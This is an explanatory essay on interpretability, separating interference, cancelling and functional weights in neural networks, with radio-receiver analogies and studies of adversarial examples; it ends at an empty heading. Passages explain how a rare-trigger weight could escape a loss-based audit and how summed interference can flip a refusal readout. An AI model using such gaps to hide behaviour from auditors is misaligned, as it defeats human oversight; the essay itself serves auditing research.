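# Telling interference-cancelling weights from functional weights in neural networks

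## Background: how features share dimensions and disturb each other

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its internal parts as well as its behaviour. Among these parts are the weights, which are fixed after training and act on every input. Someone who audits a network for unwanted behaviour would like to read its weights much as a programmer reads source code. This is difficult partly because large networks appear to hold far more pieces of information than they have room to keep apart, so the pieces disturb one another. Some weights may do nothing except offset that disturbance. Removing such a weight makes the network worse, even though the weight doesn't correspond to any rule of the task. No published method can yet pick these weights out of a large model.

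### Features and directions

At each layer a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this vector, for example that a text is in French or that a picture shows a dog's head. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, assume that each feature has its own direction in the space. If feature *i* is present with strength xᵢ and has direction wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum

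h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Word embeddings give the familiar illustration: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

A space of *m* dimensions holds at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. A network that stores more features than that is in superposition, and some of its directions must overlap. The simplest way to read feature *i* back is to take the dot product of h with the feature's own direction. For directions of length one this gives

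wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term is the signal. The sum after it is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ.

When features are sparse, the benefit of sharing dimensions can outweigh the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension, each independently active with probability *p*. The network writes one feature as +1 and the other as −1. A ReLU, the function that passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, then recovers the first feature from the positive side and the second from the negative side. The scheme fails only when both are active, so its expected squared error is 2p². Giving the dimension to one feature and dropping the other has an expected squared error of *p*. Sharing therefore has the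 lower error whenever *p* is below one half. For features active one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without. The scheme needs the ReLU because the best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### Three features in a plane

In a slightly larger case, three features share a plane, each represented by a unit vector at 120 degrees to the other two. The dot product of any two vectors is −1/2, so each feature's readout includes −1/2 times the value of each of the other features.

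| Feature values | Readouts before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly. When two are equally active, each readout loses half its value, and a weak feature next to a strong one disappears. When all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can then distinguish this case from one in which no features are active.

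Training produces such arrangements without help. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a feature vector x to h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a bias. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were often active, but as they became sparser it stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs. In larger runs, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, features clustered in regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this regularity is partly specific to the toy model. The way the model handles interference is probably more general. Negative interference causes no error while only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets it to zero.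 A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, and that part of the bias only blocks noise and carries no information about the task.

The evidence for superposition in large language models is still indirect. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) say the main evidence is that sparse autoencoders succeed at extracting interpretable directions.

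### The residual stream and its virtual weights

Language models are transformers, stacks of layers that alternate between attention, which moves information from one word position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of neurons. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of everything that earlier layers have produced. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that multiplying the writing matrix of an early layer by the reading matrix of a later one gives the direct linear connection between them, however many layers lie in between. They called the entries of this product virtual weights. An MLP layer typically has four times as many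 neurons as the stream has dimensions, so in the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have a hundred neurons for every dimension of the stream, and so do the later layers.

Single neurons are poor units for interpreting these connections because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to find better units. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates the computation as well as the representation. Each transcoder feature reads along an encoder direction and writes along a decoder direction. The virtual weight from one feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction.

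In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight between two features then sums the decoders that lie between them. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The features are thus an approximation, and they can misrepresent the model's computation in ways that the reconstruction error does not reveal. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which the transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still matched the model's behaviour. Any claim about a virtual weight is therefore relative to the chosen features.

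### Weights in superposition

Even with a perfect set of features, there would still be a problem because the connections between features have to pass through the same narrow stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition and demonstrate it by reinterpreting the 2022 toy model as a circuit meant to copy each feature to itself. The ideal weights for this task form the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The actual virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. For the three vectors in the plane, this matrix has ones on the diagonal and −1/2 in the other six entries, even though the task requires no connections between different features.

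Longer training cannot remove these entries. A matrix that passes through two dimensions has rank at most two, so it cannot equal the identity on three features, which has rank three. Training can only move the unwanted entries around or shrink some at the expense of others. In one of Olah and colleagues' models, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, 2,000 trained numbers determine 10,000 virtual weights, so most of those weights cannot vary independently.

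Interference also occurs in a trained language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because the tokens are the model's own vocabulary, a badly extracted feature cannot explain this weight.

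### The shared radio channel

Radio engineers have long worked on a problem of the same form. In code-division multiple access (CDMA), a scheme for mobile networks, all users transmit at once over the same band. Each has a signature, a fixed sequence of M short pulses called chips, and sends a symbol by multiplying the whole signature by it. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, write the received signal as

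x = Σᵣ hᵣbᵣdᵣ + e

where dᵣ is the signature of user *r*, bᵣ the symbol, hᵣ the strength at which it arrives, and e noise. Apart from the noise, this is the sum of features from before. To recover one user, the receiver can take the dot product of x with that user's signature. In a small example in *Quantum multiplexing with optical coherent states* (2009), three users have perpendicular signatures of eight chips, and the dot product comes to +8 for a transmitted 1 and −8 for a 0. A fourth user then joins with a signature that slightly overlaps the others. Its readout comes to 6, which the receiver still decodes correctly as a 1.

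Unequal signal strengths make the problem harder. Karakasis and Saad consider phones at the edge of a cell, whose signals arrive along with others that are orders of magnitude stronger. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale when the feature of strength 0.4 vanished next to a feature of strength 1. Engineers have designed receivers for such conditions and worked out exactly what a good linear receiver should subtract.

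| Radio channel | Neural network |
|---|---|
| User | Feature |
| Symbol times received strength | Value of the feature |
| Signature | Direction along which the feature is written |
| Chips per signature | Dimensions of the residual stream |
| Receiver | The next layer that reads the feature |
| Load: users per chip | Load: features per dimension |
| Channel noise | Anything in the activation that the features leave unexplained |

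The correspondence is inexact. An engineer chooses the signatures and the receiver knows them, while a network learns its directions in training and an auditor has to estimate them. Learned directions can also follow the statistics of the data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to store 10,000 words from Wikipedia text. They found that words which occur together receive overlapping directions, so interference from "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise separates incidental interference from structural interference, in which concepts overlap because they are related. An overlap between two directions therefore does not prove that the weight between them is noise.

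In the simple CDMA model, every user transmits all the time, because a 0 is sent as the negative of a 1. But most features in a neural network are inactive on most inputs, so the network can probably handle a much higher load.

A communications receiver is done once it has recovered the symbol, but a layer must compute something new from what it reads and pass on the result, including any errors. Detection theory therefore covers only part of what a layer does. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, theory predicts that a network computing in superposition has to correct interference along the way while preserving the signal along feature directions.

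Radio noise also has a different origin, since it comes from outside and is independent of the users. The toy model has no noise term, and most of what disturbs a readout in a network is interference from the network's other features. The active features and the weights determine this interference exactly, so it is plausible that training would produce weights to cancel it.

### What an auditor wants from the weights

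Ameisen and colleagues mostly explain their models one prompt at a time, by tracing which active features contributed to a particular output. An auditor also needs to know what a model would do on prompts that nobody has tried. The weights are the natural place to look, because they apply to every input. Olah and colleagues think interference may be the fundamental bottleneck for analyzing weights in this way. They suspect that an audit for alignment could ignore interference weights, though they are not fully convinced. These weights are still part of the network, and one hypothesis is that they are a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that fool a model.

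A weight like the one from "IN" to "utions" doesn't help the model, and measuring the loss can expose it. Cancelling weights are harder to detect. If the three-vector network has a plain linear readout, we can add a neuron that computes ReLU(w₂·h) and passes half of its output to readout 1. When only feature 2 is active, with strength *t*, readout 1 would be −t/2 without the neuron. The neuron adds t/2, which makes it zero. When only feature 1 is active, the neuron outputs zero. The neuron makes the network more accurate, so removing it would raise the loss. But an auditor who follows the path through this neuron finds a weight of +1/2 from feature 2 to readout 1, and may well conclude that the network treats feature 2 as evidence for feature 1, even though the task contains no such relation.

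Trained transformers show hints of similar arrangements. Elhage and colleagues (2021) noticed MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these neurons may delete information that other layers have written to the residual stream. Turner and colleagues describe in more detail a feature that responds to line breaks in repetitive computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from token position, which seems to have little to do with line breaks. Position also reaches the feature through attention, where it has almost exactly the opposite effect (regressing one path on the other gives a slope of −0.993, with r² = 0.912), so the two paths add up to a roughly constant offset. An auditor who read only the direct path would report that the feature tracks position. The regression does not show whether one path developed to cancel the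 other or both are by-products of something else.

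## Deciding what the audit must separate, and why

A virtual weight between two features can exist for three reasons. It is a functional weight if the network's task requires the connection. It is an interference weight if the connection is an unwanted by-product of features sharing dimensions. It is a cancelling weight if it improves the output only by offsetting or blocking such a by-product, as the extra neuron did in the three-vector example.

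In interpretability research, "interference weight" refers to the disturbance itself. The term could be misread as a weight that suppresses a disturbance, because radio engineers call such suppression "interference cancellation". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* defines interference weights as linear interactions through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah and colleagues call the other weights "real", which leaves cancelling weights without a separate name.

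### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues offer two ways to make the term precise. One compares the observed virtual weights U with the ideal weights A, which the network would have if it did not need to squeeze its features into a smaller space:

interference = U − A

Olah and colleagues also trained a harder toy model to imitate y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A holds sparse random connections among 128 features and every entry of v is −0.1. In the earlier copying task, A is the identity matrix. The network has to pass the features through 16 dimensions. Functional and interference weights overlap in size in this model, so an auditor can't separate them by ignoring the small ones.

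The other definition uses the loss L:

ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = L(U with Uᵢⱼ set to zero) − L(U)

A weight is real if ablating it raises the loss, and interference otherwise. When Olah and colleagues compared measures that need less compute, they counted a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

For three vectors in a plane, followed by a ReLU, the definitions agree. The weight of −1/2 from feature 2 to output 1 should ideally be zero, and ablating it lowers the loss because it can pull output 1 below the correct value but never towards it.

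The two definitions disagree about weights that compression has made too small. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8. The first definition splits the observed weight into a real part of 1 and an interference part of −0.2. The second counts the whole 0.8 as real, because removing it would raise the loss. If the network has dropped the connection entirely, the first definition gives an interference of −1 even though there is no weight to inspect. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adopts the second, loss-based definition, so it classifies whole weights instead of splitting each one into real and interference parts.

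Both definitions are impractical to apply to every weight of a large model. The ideal weights of such a model are unknown, and estimating them directly would mean storing and training a matrix with an entry for every pair of features. The loss-based definition requires a separate ablation for every pair. A dictionary of 30 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has about 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs.

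### Where cancelling weights end up

Cancelling weights and functional weights both lower the loss, so the loss-based definition puts them in the same class. The three-vector network with the plain linear readout gives a numerical example. A direct weight of −1/2 runs from feature 2 to readout 1, and the extra neuron adds a path of +1/2 that offsets it. Suppose at most one feature is active at a time, each with probability *q*, and its strength *t* is uniform between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of readout 1 then changes as follows.

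| Ablation of | Effect on readout 1 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional weight from feature 1 (+1) | 0 instead of *t* when feature 1 is active | *q*/3 |
| Neuron's path from feature 2 (+1/2) | −*t*/2 instead of 0 when feature 2 is active | *q*/12 |
| Direct weight from feature 2 (−1/2) | *t*/2 instead of 0 when feature 2 is active | *q*/12 |
| Both connections from feature 2 | None | 0 |

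If each feature is active 2% of the time, *q*/12 is about 0.0017, well above the threshold of 0.0001. The neuron's path and the direct weight therefore both pass as real, even though the direct weight is the interference that the neuron offsets. Once another connection balances an interference weight, removing the interference weight alone also does damage. Only ablating both connections at once shows that they achieve nothing together. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) raise the more general objection that ablating one weight at a time ignores interactions between weights, and they evaluate whole sets of weights instead.

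The comparison with ideal weights has the opposite problem. A network without interference would not need a cancelling weight, so neither path from feature 2 appears among the ideal weights, and the comparison counts both as interference. If the auditor adds the two paths before comparing, they sum to zero whenever feature 2 is active alone, so there seems to be nothing to explain.

Using both definitions together narrows things down, though not all the way.

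| Type of weight | Among the ideal weights? | Loss when ablated alone |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Yes | Rises |
| Interference that nothing offsets | No | Falls or stays the same |
| Interference that another path offsets | No | Rises |
| Cancelling | No | Rises |
| Overlap between features that occur together | No | Rises |

The last row covers overlaps like the one between "December" and "Christmas", which Prieto and colleagues found to be helpful. A weight of this kind encodes a regularity in the data and doesn't offset any interference, so it is closer to the functional weights, even though an ideal copying circuit would not contain it. To tell the last three rows apart, an auditor also needs to test whether a weight's benefit depends on interference being present.

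### When two features share one weight

The first definition writes each observed weight as a sum, but this does not necessarily mean that the network first had a real weight and compression then added noise to it. Olah and colleagues once assumed a similar history but now doubt it. Their counterexample has two features, each of which the network must multiply by two. In a large network, each feature has its own weight of 2. If we compress both features into one dimension with opposite signs and a ReLU for each, as in the earlier two-feature example, a single weight of 2 doubles whichever feature is active.

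If compressed weights were sums, each feature would contribute 2 and the shared weight would be 4. The correct value is 2, the maximum of the two contributions. Olah and colleagues suspect that weights combine in roughly this way in some other cases, apart from complications with signs. Treating the shared weight as a single meaningful unit works when the features are exact opposites. But at other angles, as in their model with 128 features, the features share their weights only in part and need different values.

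This matters for any method meant to recover the large network by undoing a linear compression. Techniques from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a sparse signal from a few linear measurements, would need the map from large to small weights to be linear. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits trained weights into a sum of components, makes the same assumption. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition separates circuits from interference in a network where the interference is known.

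The example does leave a three-way classification standing, but at a different level. Multiplying out the matrices gives four virtual weights:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 2 | −2 |
| To output 2 | −2 | 2 |

The two positive entries are functional and the two negative ones are interference, which the ReLUs block as long as the features are not active together. All four depend on the same trained parameter, so that parameter cannot be classified as functional or interfering, although each virtual weight can. The subtraction U − A is still valid arithmetic, but the network does not contain a real part and a noise part that could be stored separately.

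Sometimes even a single virtual weight is too small a unit to audit. Let feature 1 have the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 the direction (0.6, 0.8). A readout that projects on (1, 0) picks up 0.6 of feature 2. The readout vector (1, −0.75) still returns feature 1 in full, but feature 2 now contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The virtual weight from feature 2 to this readout is therefore zero, so neither the interference nor its cancellation shows up in U. In these coordinates the correction is confined to the entry −0.75, but a rotation of the plane would spread it over both entries. The choice of coordinates in such a space is often arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to word embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and obtain an identical model. The cancelling role therefore belongs to the readout vector as a whole, and the auditor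 can see it by comparing that vector with feature 1's direction.

In the example with the extra neuron, the role belongs to a pair of paths. Each path looks helpful on its own, and the loss treats the two symmetrically. The direct path counts as interference and the neuron's path as cancelling because three directions in a plane have to overlap, whereas nothing forces the network to have the neuron. An auditor is therefore classifying roles, and may have to assign them to a virtual weight, a readout vector or a set of paths, depending on where the cancellation happens.

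### The case for ignoring interference weights

Whether all this work is necessary depends on what the auditor wants to know. Olah and colleagues regard interference weights as essentially noise. These weights should disappear if one could fine-tune an enlarged network in which every pair of features had its own free weight. They call this a simplification. Extracted features are often slightly impure, and keeping some of the interference can then slightly lower the loss. Fine-tuning might also create new superposition or teach the network connections that the original never had.

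The argument is attractive to an auditor looking for misaligned aims, because an aim that guides behaviour across many situations presumably needs many weights that work together. Training would have to produce those weights, since accidental overlaps between directions are unlikely to be so organised. The auditor could then read only the real weights. Olah and colleagues lean towards this view, but say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They also suggest that global analysis of a model may be possible only if the claim is true.

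The loss-based definition averages a weight's effect over a dataset, so a weight that matters only on very rare inputs scores close to zero, with or without superposition. Suppose a weight lowers the loss by 5 whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one input in a million. The weight's average effect is 0.000005, a twentieth of the threshold in the toy experiments. If the phrase is missing from the auditor's data, the measured effect is exactly zero. In either case, the auditor would discard the weight as interference, although an audit should find hidden behaviour of this kind. Interference that merely follows from the geometry may be safe to ignore, but a low score on the training data doesn't show that a weight is that kind of interference.

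### Adversarial examples

There is also evidence that adversarial examples can exploit ordinary interference to change what a network does. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each by 0.05 adds only 0.005 per feature to the target's readout, but 0.5 in total. A slightly negative bias can block the small amount of interference that arises on ordinary inputs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this works only if the total interference is limited, and an attacker can exceed that limit by activating the right features at once. So a cancelling parameter that works well in training may fail under attack.

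Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more vulnerable as the number of features per dimension rose. They hesitated to draw conclusions about practice because there are good theories of adversarial examples that do not involve superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models of the same type to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were active. For attacks built from the known feature directions, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the models are attacked, so this correlation alone would not show that superposition causes vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis therefore also tested whether making models more robust reduces superposition. When half of the training loss came from adversarial inputs, the models became more robust and stored fewer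 features per dimension at the same sparsity.

Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because they could not change its superposition. Instead, they counted active sparse autoencoder features. In the last stage of the network, an iterative attack raised the average count from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase to 351 is consistent with the idea that strong attacks activate many interfering features, but it could also mean that an autoencoder responds to any unusual activation with extra features.

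Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. Their synthetic network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions and has to name the class with the most evidence. Because the rule is known, they could recompute the correct answer after each alteration and count only genuine mistakes. If Wₑ is the compressing matrix and wⱼ and wₖ are the readout vectors of two classes, the most efficient alteration δ for pushing an input from class *j* towards class *k* satisfies

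δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The attack changes each part of the input in proportion to how well that part's direction lines up with the difference between the two readouts. If the class directions were perpendicular, only the evidence for *j* and *k* would change, but when they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by a standard search procedure. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attempts at each tested strength succeeded. The arrangement of features also explained when an attack on one network would fool another. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on uncorrelated inputs,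 whose arrangements differed each time, while 98% transferred when strongly correlated inputs made the arrangements nearly the same.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier. For each successful attack, they compared the predicted and actual effects of the alteration on classes other than the source and target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. The narrowest layer also reduced ordinary accuracy from 89% to 59%, but a second architecture that kept its accuracy better showed the same growth in interference. Attacks still succeeded in the 10-dimensional model, where interference explained little of their structure, so they conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

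Later work complicates the link between robustness and the amount of superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a network effectively uses from the spread of activity across its sparse autoencoder features. Adversarial training raised this number to as much as twice its original value in two-class problems and lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class problems. If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, the number should always have fallen. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. The estimate depends on the autoencoder, and it counts features without measuring how harmfully they overlap, so a network could hold more features and still be more robust if they overlapped less harmfully. Gorton and Lewis similarly found that their robust models were often more robust than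 their level of superposition predicted.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) studied which features adversarial training removes. In a toy model with 30 strong and 70 weak features, it removed exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels tested. In the models with uniform features, the features it removed had more harmful overlaps than the ones it kept. The clean split between strong and weak features is probably due largely to the experiment's design. The strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones, and the attack's strength was a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 by a rough calculation. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily overwhelm it.

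These experiments are good evidence that attackers can use interference, but weaker evidence that interference is the main cause of adversarial examples in large networks. An auditor who wants to know what aims a network has learned may be able to ignore interference weights. But an audit of what someone could make the network do has to include them, because an attacker might activate a dangerous feature through connections that never matter on ordinary data. Unusual inputs could have the same effect without an attacker if they combine features in ways the training data did not.

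### Discarding the cancelling weights

Removing cancelling weights can change what a network does, even though they encode no relation from the task. Suppose a network refuses a request when its readout for "poison" exceeds 0.5, and the direction for "cooking" overlaps with the one for "poison" by 0.6. A cooking question of strength 1 would then push the poison readout to 0.6, and the network would refuse to answer. A second path from "cooking" contributes −0.6, which brings the readout back to zero, so the network answers the question.

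If the auditor deletes only the second path, the remaining weights describe a network that refuses to discuss cooking. They still include all the functional weights but no longer produce the observed behaviour. If the auditor deletes only the interference, a request that involves both cooking and poison, each with strength 1, gives a poison readout of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the network appears to comply with a request that the original network would refuse. The description is correct in both cases only if the auditor keeps both connections or removes both.

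Removing them together works here because they cancel exactly. If the second path contributed −0.5, the real network would have 0.1 of leftover interference that the cleaned description lacks. One such remainder is harmless, but an attacker could add up many of them. A cleaned description can therefore fairly describe what the network has learned and still mispredict some of its outputs. The virtual weights are products of shared matrices and, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes, ablating a single one does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. To check for mispredictions, the auditor therefore has to run the cleaned description as a separate, enlarged model and compare its outputs with the original's.

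## Working out what ideal linear cancellation looks like

An auditor has to know what good cancellation looks like to recognise a cancelling weight. Radio engineers have worked this out exactly for linear readouts, which take a weighted sum of the received values. A network layer also starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the engineers' results indicate what its reading weights should be if it needs a clean copy of one feature.

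Let each feature *i* have a signature sᵢ of length one and a value xᵢ. The activation vector is

a = x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + e

where e, the part that the features leave unexplained, is treated as noise with variance σ² along every axis. A readout of feature 1 is a vector g, and its output is the dot product g·a. The two features from the earlier readout example, with s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0.6, 0.8), are enough to show how the engineers' readouts differ.

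### The matched filter and the decorrelating detector

The matched filter uses the feature's own signature as the readout. For feature 1 its output is x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus noise of variance σ². If we apply the matched filters of all features and list their outputs as y, then

y = Rx + n

where R contains the overlaps, Rᵢⱼ = sᵢ·sⱼ, and n is the noise after filtering. In the example, R has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries cause the interference, so a receiver can remove it by multiplying y by the inverse of R:

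R⁻¹y = x + R⁻¹n

This is the decorrelating detector. The first row of R⁻¹ is (1.5625, −0.9375), which makes the readout of feature 1

g = 1.5625 × (1, 0) − 0.9375 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, −0.75)

This is the readout that removed feature 2 in the earlier example. It gives the second axis a large weight, even though feature 1 has no component along it.

The second coordinate also adds its own noise, so the noise variance at the output is (1² + 0.75²)σ² = 1.5625σ². *Linear Multiuser Detector* (Liu and Vinnakota, 2005) gives the general factor for two features with overlap ρ as 1/(1 − ρ²). An overlap of 0.1 raises the noise variance by about 1%, and an overlap of 0.9 multiplies it by more than five.

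Another way to get this readout is geometric, and *MMSE Interference Suppression for Direct-Sequence Spread-Spectrum CDMA* (Madhow and Honig, 1994) uses it in its analysis. This method subtracts from s₁ the part that lies in the span of the other signatures. The result is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which responds to feature 1 but not to feature 2. Dividing by 0.64 restores the signal to full strength and gives (1, −0.75) again, but it also magnifies the noise. The squared length of the leftover vector is 0.64, the reciprocal of 1.5625. If s₁ lay in the span of the other signatures, nothing would be left over and the method would fail.

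The decorrelating detector doesn't require the other signals' strengths as input. Lupas and Verdú (1989), in *Linear Multiuser Detectors for Synchronous Code-Division Multiple-Access Channels*, showed that it resists strong interferers as well as the optimum detector does, although the optimum detector's computation grows exponentially with the number of users.

### Weighing interference against noise

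Removing the interference completely isn't always worth the extra noise. Let P be the mean square of feature 2's value. The matched filter's mean squared error is 0.36P + σ², and the decorrelating readout's is 1.5625σ², so the matched filter is better whenever P is below 1.5625σ².

The MMSE detector minimises the average of (x₁ − g·a)² directly. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

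E[aaᵀ] g = E[x₁a]

where E denotes an average over inputs. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and mean square 1, and let S be the matrix whose columns are the signatures. The equation then becomes

g = (SSᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ s₁

For σ² = 0.25, the matrix in brackets has rows (1.61, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.89), and the readout is approximately (0.740, −0.399).

| Readout of feature 1 | Vector | Weight from feature 1 | Weight from feature 2 | Noise variance | Mean squared error | Signal-to-interference ratio |
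|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched filter | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| Decorrelating | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2.56 |
| MMSE | (0.740, −0.399) | 0.740 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 2.85 |

The last column gives the ratio of signal power to the combined power of interference and noise. This ratio is a fairer comparison than squared error, because the MMSE readout lowers its squared error partly by shrinking its whole output. Madhow and Honig prove that no linear readout has a higher ratio than the MMSE readout. If we rescale the MMSE readout to pass feature 1 at full strength, it becomes (1, −0.54) and cuts the interference by about 72%, from 0.6 to 0.17.

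The MMSE readout approaches the decorrelating one as the noise approaches zero or the interfering signal grows. It approaches a multiple of the matched filter as the interfering signal weakens. The weak-signal case matters for neural networks because most features are inactive most of the time. If feature 2 is active on 2% of inputs with strength 1, its mean square is 0.02. At a noise variance of 0.25, the MMSE readout cancels only about 5% of feature 2's interference, but at a noise variance of 0.001 it would cancel about 93%. An auditor who finds little cancellation therefore can't conclude that the layer handles interference poorly.

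Correlation between features has a similar effect. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5, activity in feature 2 is evidence for feature 1, so the best readout keeps more of it, and the weight from feature 2 rises from 0.125 to 0.23. At a correlation of about 0.81, the best readout is a multiple of the matched filter, with no correction. Overlap helps here, as in the "December" and "Christmas" case.

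The MMSE equation is useful to an auditor whose dictionary of features is incomplete, because the auditor can estimate E[aaᵀ] by averaging over recorded activations, without knowing what any of the features are. If feature 1 is uncorrelated with the rest, the ideal readout follows from this matrix and s₁ alone. Karakasis and Saad describe a 1998 method by Wang and Poor that uses the same idea to suppress interference from users whose signatures the receiver doesn't know.

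Training can also find such a readout. Madhow and Honig designed their filters to adapt to the received signal without explicit knowledge of the interferers. In early experiments on a similar task, described in *Neural Net Receivers in Multiple-Access Communications*, Paris, Orsak and colleagues trained small two-layer neural networks to receive one user's bits while another user transmitted with up to four times the energy. In simulations, the networks' error rate was at least ten times lower than the matched filter's and close to the optimum receiver's. A network with a preset first layer had nearly the same decision boundary as the optimum receiver, while one with all its layers trained was more conservative. The experiments never had more users than chips, so the networks did not have to deal with superposition.

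### What the virtual weights hide

The columns for features 1 and 2 in the table are virtual weights. For the decorrelating readout, these weights are (1, 0), the same as in a network whose features are perpendicular and need no correction.

The correction is visible only in the matrices before they are multiplied, where the auditor can compare the readout with the signature. The decorrelating readout splits into two parts:

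(1, −0.75) = (1, 0) + (0, −0.75)

The first part of the readout lies along s₁ and collects the signal. The second is perpendicular to s₁, so it affects only what the readout receives from other features and from noise. The decorrelating readout is about 37 degrees from s₁, compared with 28 degrees for the MMSE readout.

A perpendicular part can implement part of the task as well as correct for overlap. Suppose the task requires the quantity x₁ − 0.6x₂. The readout (1, −1.5) produces it exactly. Half of the −1.5 offsets the overlap, and the other half implements the required relation. The virtual weight of −0.6 shows the relation, but finding the correction requires comparing the readout with the signatures. Here the two roles share a single trained number, so the auditor can't keep one and delete the other.

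The size of the correction also depends on the coordinates. Multiplying every activation by S⁻¹, and adjusting the readouts to match, turns the two signatures into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decorrelating readout becomes (1, 0), which contains no correction, and the noise in the first coordinate now has variance 1.5625σ². An angle between two directions is therefore informative only if the auditor has a reason to prefer one set of coordinates, such as one in which the noise is equally strong in all directions. When there are more features than dimensions, no change of coordinates can make all the signatures perpendicular.

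The encoder direction of a sparse autoencoder feature may differ from its decoder direction because the autoencoder is correcting for overlap between features. This difference doesn't show that the language model makes the same correction. To check whether it does, the auditor needs the model's own reading weights.

### More features than dimensions

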